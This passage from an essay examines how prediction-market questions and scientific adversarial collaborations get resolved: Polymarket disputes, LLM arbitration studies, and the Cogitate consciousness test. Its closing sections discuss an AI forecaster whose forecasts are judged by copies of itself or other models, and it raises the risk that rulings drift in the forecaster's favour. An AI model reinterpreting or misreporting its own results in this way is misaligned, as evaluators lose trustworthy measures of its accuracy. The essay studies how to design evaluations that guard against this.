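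Bettors on the other side pointed out that he wore no tie, and some denied that the jacket and trousers matched. They also had a precedent in an identical question from May, which Bankless notes had resolved to "no" although Zelenskyy had worn a similar black outfit then. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, a blog column on prediction markets, explains that most news organizations had refused to call the earlier outfit a suit but later began using the word. UMA's voters had to respect both their own precedents and the media consensus, which conflicted by the end of June.

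The question first resolved to "yes", but after a challenge the voters settled on "no". Both results drew accusations of manipulation, according to The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves*. UMA's co-founder, Hart Lambur, rejected the accusations and told Craig of DL News that voters have a strong incentive to follow Polymarket's rules. A menswear commentator told *Wired* that the outfit met the technical definition of a suit but that most people wouldn't think of it as one.

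The rule had a deadline and a way to check the answer, but it left "suit" undefined. Even a clairvoyant who knew the fabric, the cut and every headline couldn't have answered the question. It is also hard to accuse either side of reinterpreting the question, because each could cite a standard that existed before Zelenskyy wore the outfit. The vote decided who got paid, but it didn't persuade the losers that they had misread the word.

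### Defining the word moves the argument

A definition would have helped, but people can argue about definitions too. Another Polymarket question was whether the United States would invade Venezuela, and its rule defined an invasion as an offensive "intended to establish control over any portion of Venezuela". In January 2026, American forces bombed the country and captured its president, and the US government announced that it would run Venezuela, though it later retreated from this. Polymarket resolved the question to "no", and people who had bet on "yes" objected, but the argument was now about what the United States had intended rather than what "invade" means.

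Naming a source can also go wrong. Kalshi, a rival site whose staff decide outcomes themselves, took bets on how many people would watch the Oscars and promised to use the figure published by a major news source. The *New York Times* published a preliminary figure without labelling it as such, then a higher one the next day. Kalshi followed its rule by sticking to the first figure, and paid out on the wrong number. Polymarket relied on a research institute's maps for a question about whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad. Hours before the question resolved, the institute's map falsely showed the town as captured, and Polymarket settled on "yes". The institute later called the change unapproved. An AI that trusts its named source would have made the same mistake.

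Astral Codex Ten attributes most disputes about rules to honest ambiguity, because "you just can't specify every possible state of the world beforehand". It makes an exception for a question about whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States. In March 2025, bettors who wanted a "yes" lobbied the voters ruling on the question at a time when few people were paying attention. They won although the two countries had no official agreement, which shows that the quality of an outside ruling depends on the people who make it.

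### Disputes are rare and hard to foresee

In *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) collected 140,582 Polymarket events and found disputes in 558, or about 0.4%. Those disputes involved $972 million in bets, about a fifth of it on questions about Zelenskyy's clothes. The low rate is encouraging, but somebody has to risk money to start a dispute, so wrong rulings on small questions may go undisputed. Questions with obvious answers also lower the rate.

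The researchers then tested whether models could tell from a rule's text which questions people would later dispute. They mixed 549 disputed questions with 549 undisputed ones, so guessing would score 50%. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 57%, and GPT-4o scored 40%. Wen and colleagues conclude that the clarity of the wording doesn't determine whether people dispute a question. They think disputes mostly come from later events, such as conflicting reports or delayed official confirmation.

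This goes a little too far. "Wear a suit" sounds clear until a man who avoids suits wears something between a suit and a uniform. The wording was ambiguous, but nobody could see that before the event. GPT-4o's score is also too low to be bad luck. By the study's figures, it flagged only 26% of the disputed questions but about 46% of the undisputed ones, so reversing its answers would have given 60% accuracy, better than any of the four models tested. The text evidently held some clue that GPT-4o interpreted the wrong way round. Perhaps people write more careful rules for questions they expect to attract a lot of money, and those questions are also more worth disputing.

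An evaluator can't count on a model to warn in May that the word "release" will cause trouble in July, so it's safer to ask the model to rule on specific borderline cases than to ask whether the wording is clear.

### How well models resolve questions

Models did better once a dispute had begun. Wen and colleagues gave five models 259 disputed questions that had since received a final ruling. The models could search the web but had to limit their searches to information from before UMA's decision. Each model answered every question three times, and the majority answer counted. DeepSeek V3.1 matched 89.6% of the rulings, Qwen Max 89.2% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 88.0%. Two versions of GPT-4o matched 78.4% and 71.4%.

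These figures may overstate how well the models did. The final rulings were online by then, and the research on simulated ignorance and date-filtered searches showed that telling a model to ignore later information is weak protection. The study also doesn't report how many of the rulings were "no". About 71% of the questions that Bosse and colleagues generated resolved "no". If the disputed questions were similar, a program that always answered "no" would do about as well as the weaker version of GPT-4o. A model can also match a ruling and still be wrong, as it would have been if it had agreed with the vote on the mineral deal.

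Bosse and colleagues checked their automated resolver against a person instead. Three agents running on Gemini 3 Pro, one of them with different instructions, researched each of the 1,499 questions. If they disagreed, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 broke the tie. An expert then carefully resolved 100 of the questions and found that the system had made four errors. It had given the wrong yes-or-no answer to two questions, one in each direction, and had answered two others that it should have cancelled. The researchers estimate an error rate of 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%.

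An error rate near 5% is good enough for many purposes, particularly since the expert averaged 13 minutes per question. Unlike reinterpretation, random mistakes also don't consistently favour the forecaster.

But the errors weren't all random. The three Gemini agents would not have cancelled any questions. They tended to accept snippets from Google's search results without checking whether the rules allowed those sources. All five cancellations came from Claude, which saw only the 131 questions on which the Gemini agents disagreed, so the system could not catch a wrong answer they agreed on. If 3% of all the questions needed cancelling, as in the expert's sample, there should have been about 45 cancellations.

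### Two theories of consciousness

Scientists have tried written commitments on much harder questions. In a project called Cogitate, supporters of two theories of consciousness agreed on a joint test. Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with a network's ability to influence itself, and its supporters expect to find consciousness mainly towards the back of the brain. Supporters of global neuronal workspace theory think people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, and that the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, plays a central role.

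Both camps helped write the predictions, the criteria for passing or failing, and the interpretation of each possible result. Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023) published the plan in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*, more than two years before the results appeared in *Nature*. Researchers with no stake in either theory collected and analysed the data. They showed 256 people faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds and recorded their brain activity with scanners or, in 34 patients with epilepsy, electrodes inside the skull.

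Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) reported in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* that each theory passed some tests and failed others.

| What they tested | Integrated information theory | Global neuronal workspace theory |
|---|---|---|
| Where brain activity reveals what a person sees | Predicted the back of the brain; confirmed | Predicted the front too; true for the type of image, mostly not for its orientation |
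| How long the activity lasts | Predicted activity at the back for as long as the image stayed; confirmed for the type of image, not for its orientation | Predicted a burst at the front when the image appeared and another when it vanished; only the first occurred |
| How brain areas connect | Predicted lasting synchrony within the back; not found | Predicted brief synchrony between the front and areas that recognize faces or objects; not found with the agreed measure, found with another |

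The missing second burst was the most serious problem for the workspace theory. In the planned analysis, none of the 655 electrodes at the front of the brain showed the predicted pattern. The equipment probably wasn't to blame, because electrodes elsewhere picked up responses when images vanished. The most serious problem for integrated information theory was the missing synchrony.

The researchers also changed their analysis after seeing the data. When the agreed measure of synchrony supported neither theory, they tried one that is less sensitive to noise, and the result favoured the workspace theory. They labelled this result exploratory, and readers can compare it with the published plan to decide how much to discount it.

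Both camps then wrote replies. Melanie Boly, Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi, replying for integrated information theory, argued that the results supported its main claim. They said the missing synchrony could well be due to too few electrodes, since only 12 were in the relevant early visual areas, compared with 472 at the front. They also complained that the team had loosened the agreed rule for choosing electrodes. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge the shortage but report that a stricter choice of electrodes gave similar results. Boly, Koch and Tononi's reply is an excuse rather than a reinterpretation, because it accepts that the prediction wasn't confirmed.

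Stanislas Dehaene, defending the workspace theory, came closer to reinterpretation. He suggested that participants may never have consciously noticed the images vanishing, because it had no bearing on their task. The agreed prediction was a burst when the image vanished, and Dehaene added the condition that the person must notice. Ferrante and colleagues argue that participants' experience clearly changed when the screen went blank. But Dehaene also proposed a test of his condition, in which an object disappears behind a screen so that people have more reason to pay attention. If there is still no burst when the object disappears, the revised prediction will have failed too.

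After listing the failures, Ferrante and colleagues declined to give a verdict on the theories and invited readers to weigh the evidence themselves. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026) concludes that neither theory's central prediction survived intact, but treats the limits of the measurements as the more important lesson. The next round is under way and will test the same theories in monkeys and mice, as described in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026).

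The theorists in this group of projects had to promise to take seriously any results that challenged their theories. Kahneman, who advised Cogitate, predicted beforehand that its theorists would break this promise in good faith. It is hard to say whether he was right. Both camps discussed their failed predictions at length and kept their theories, and "take seriously" doesn't specify whether that's enough, so his forecast fails the clairvoyance test too.

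Koch did concede a more specific claim. In 1998, he bet the philosopher David Chalmers a crate of wine that science would locate the seat of consciousness within 25 years. Nautilus' *Inside the Big Bet on Consciousness* (2025) recounts that Koch later handed Chalmers a bottle of Madeira on stage. Koch gave up this claim, which had a deadline and an opponent, but did not give up the theory he favoured.

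### What the adversaries say afterwards

In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) asked scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations whether anyone had changed their mind. They contacted 87 people from 18 projects, and 29 people from 13 projects answered. About 34% said beliefs had shifted, 24% said they hadn't, and 41% gave a more complicated answer.

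Nobody reported that the results had favoured the other side, and five people complained that their opponents hadn't moved far enough. The results can't have favoured both sides of a dispute, so this looks like the bias that Kahneman described, though scholars whose theories did badly may not have replied. The arbiters were more charitable, saying that results usually showed each side to be partly right, so there was seldom anything to concede. One participant admitted that an analytical choice by their own team had helped cause the original contradiction.

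Of the 29 participants, 27 said they would do it again, nine of them only under particular conditions. None thought the work was worse than their other research. These answers come from people who had finished or nearly finished a project, so they can't show how often such projects collapse. The answers also describe beliefs as participants remember them, since Isch and colleagues didn't measure those beliefs before and after the projects.

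### Incomplete wording and outside rulings

People who doubt written criteria can point to the suit, the invasion of Venezuela and the vanishing images. Each time, the parties agreed on the words and then faced a case the words didn't clearly cover. More careful wording would have prevented some of these disputes, but no wording will prevent every dispute.

Supporters of written criteria can accept all this. They need a forecaster's retreat to be visible and somebody else to decide whether to accept it, and neither requires the wording to be complete. The record mostly supports them. Anyone can compare Dehaene's added condition with the plan he had agreed to. The people who bet on a suit couldn't award themselves a win. Even in Cogitate, where nobody ruled on the theories, the neutral researchers decided which predictions had failed, and neither camp claimed that its missing result had appeared.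 The camps argued mainly about what the failures meant for their theories, which wouldn't affect a forecaster's score.

An evaluator can decide whether to trust a model without persuading it that its forecast failed. Kahneman observed that the researchers behind the discredited priming studies never conceded, yet everyone now knows that a graduate student shouldn't stake a career on such work. He thought a failing theory's decline eventually becomes obvious to everyone except perhaps the theorist.

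### When one AI resolves another's forecasts

If another AI makes the ruling, an AI forecaster can't award itself a win, but the ruling can still be wrong. Polymarket's mistakes come to light because traders who lose money complain. If an AI resolver wrongly counts a launch to testers as a release, the forecasting model has nothing at stake that would lead it to object, and the user may never learn that the ruling was open to dispute.

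The two models may also share the misreading. Suppose three resolvers each misread 5% of questions. If their mistakes are independent, all three will misread about one question in 8,000 (0.05³). If they are copies with the same habits, it could be as many as one in 20. Their agreement would look equally reassuring in both cases. Asking one model repeatedly doesn't help much. In the Polymarket study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer all three times on 248 questions but matched the ruling on only 228, so it consistently disagreed with the ruling on at least 20.

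Models from different companies are a better check, as Claude's cancellations showed, but they learn from much of the same text and may share some habits. Wen and colleagues could investigate this with data they already have. If their three best models made independent errors, all three should have disagreed with the ruling on the same question less than once in 259 questions. A much larger overlap would mean that some questions were hard for every model, that the models shared a misreading, or that the voters were wrong. People would have to read those cases to find out which. They should also check a random sample of the questions on which all the models agree with one another, because models that share a misreading won't disagree.

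None of this evidence includes a control group, so nobody knows how Polymarket's bettors would have argued without written rules, or how the consciousness researchers would have read the same data without a plan. To test the effect directly, researchers could collect several hundred forecasts by current models and add written criteria to a random half. After the outcomes, the forecasting model would resolve some forecasts from each half, a fresh copy of it would resolve others, and a model from another company would resolve the rest. The fresh copy and the other company's model would see neither the stated probability nor the forecaster's explanation. People who didn't know the outcomes would separately decide which events should count.

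The researchers would then measure how often each ruling departed from the people's reading in the forecaster's favour. If the wording matters more, criteria should reduce these departures whoever makes the ruling. If an outside ruling matters more, changing the resolver should reduce them even without criteria. If the fresh copy makes the same mistakes as the forecaster but the other company's model doesn't, a model's own copies shouldn't resolve its forecasts.
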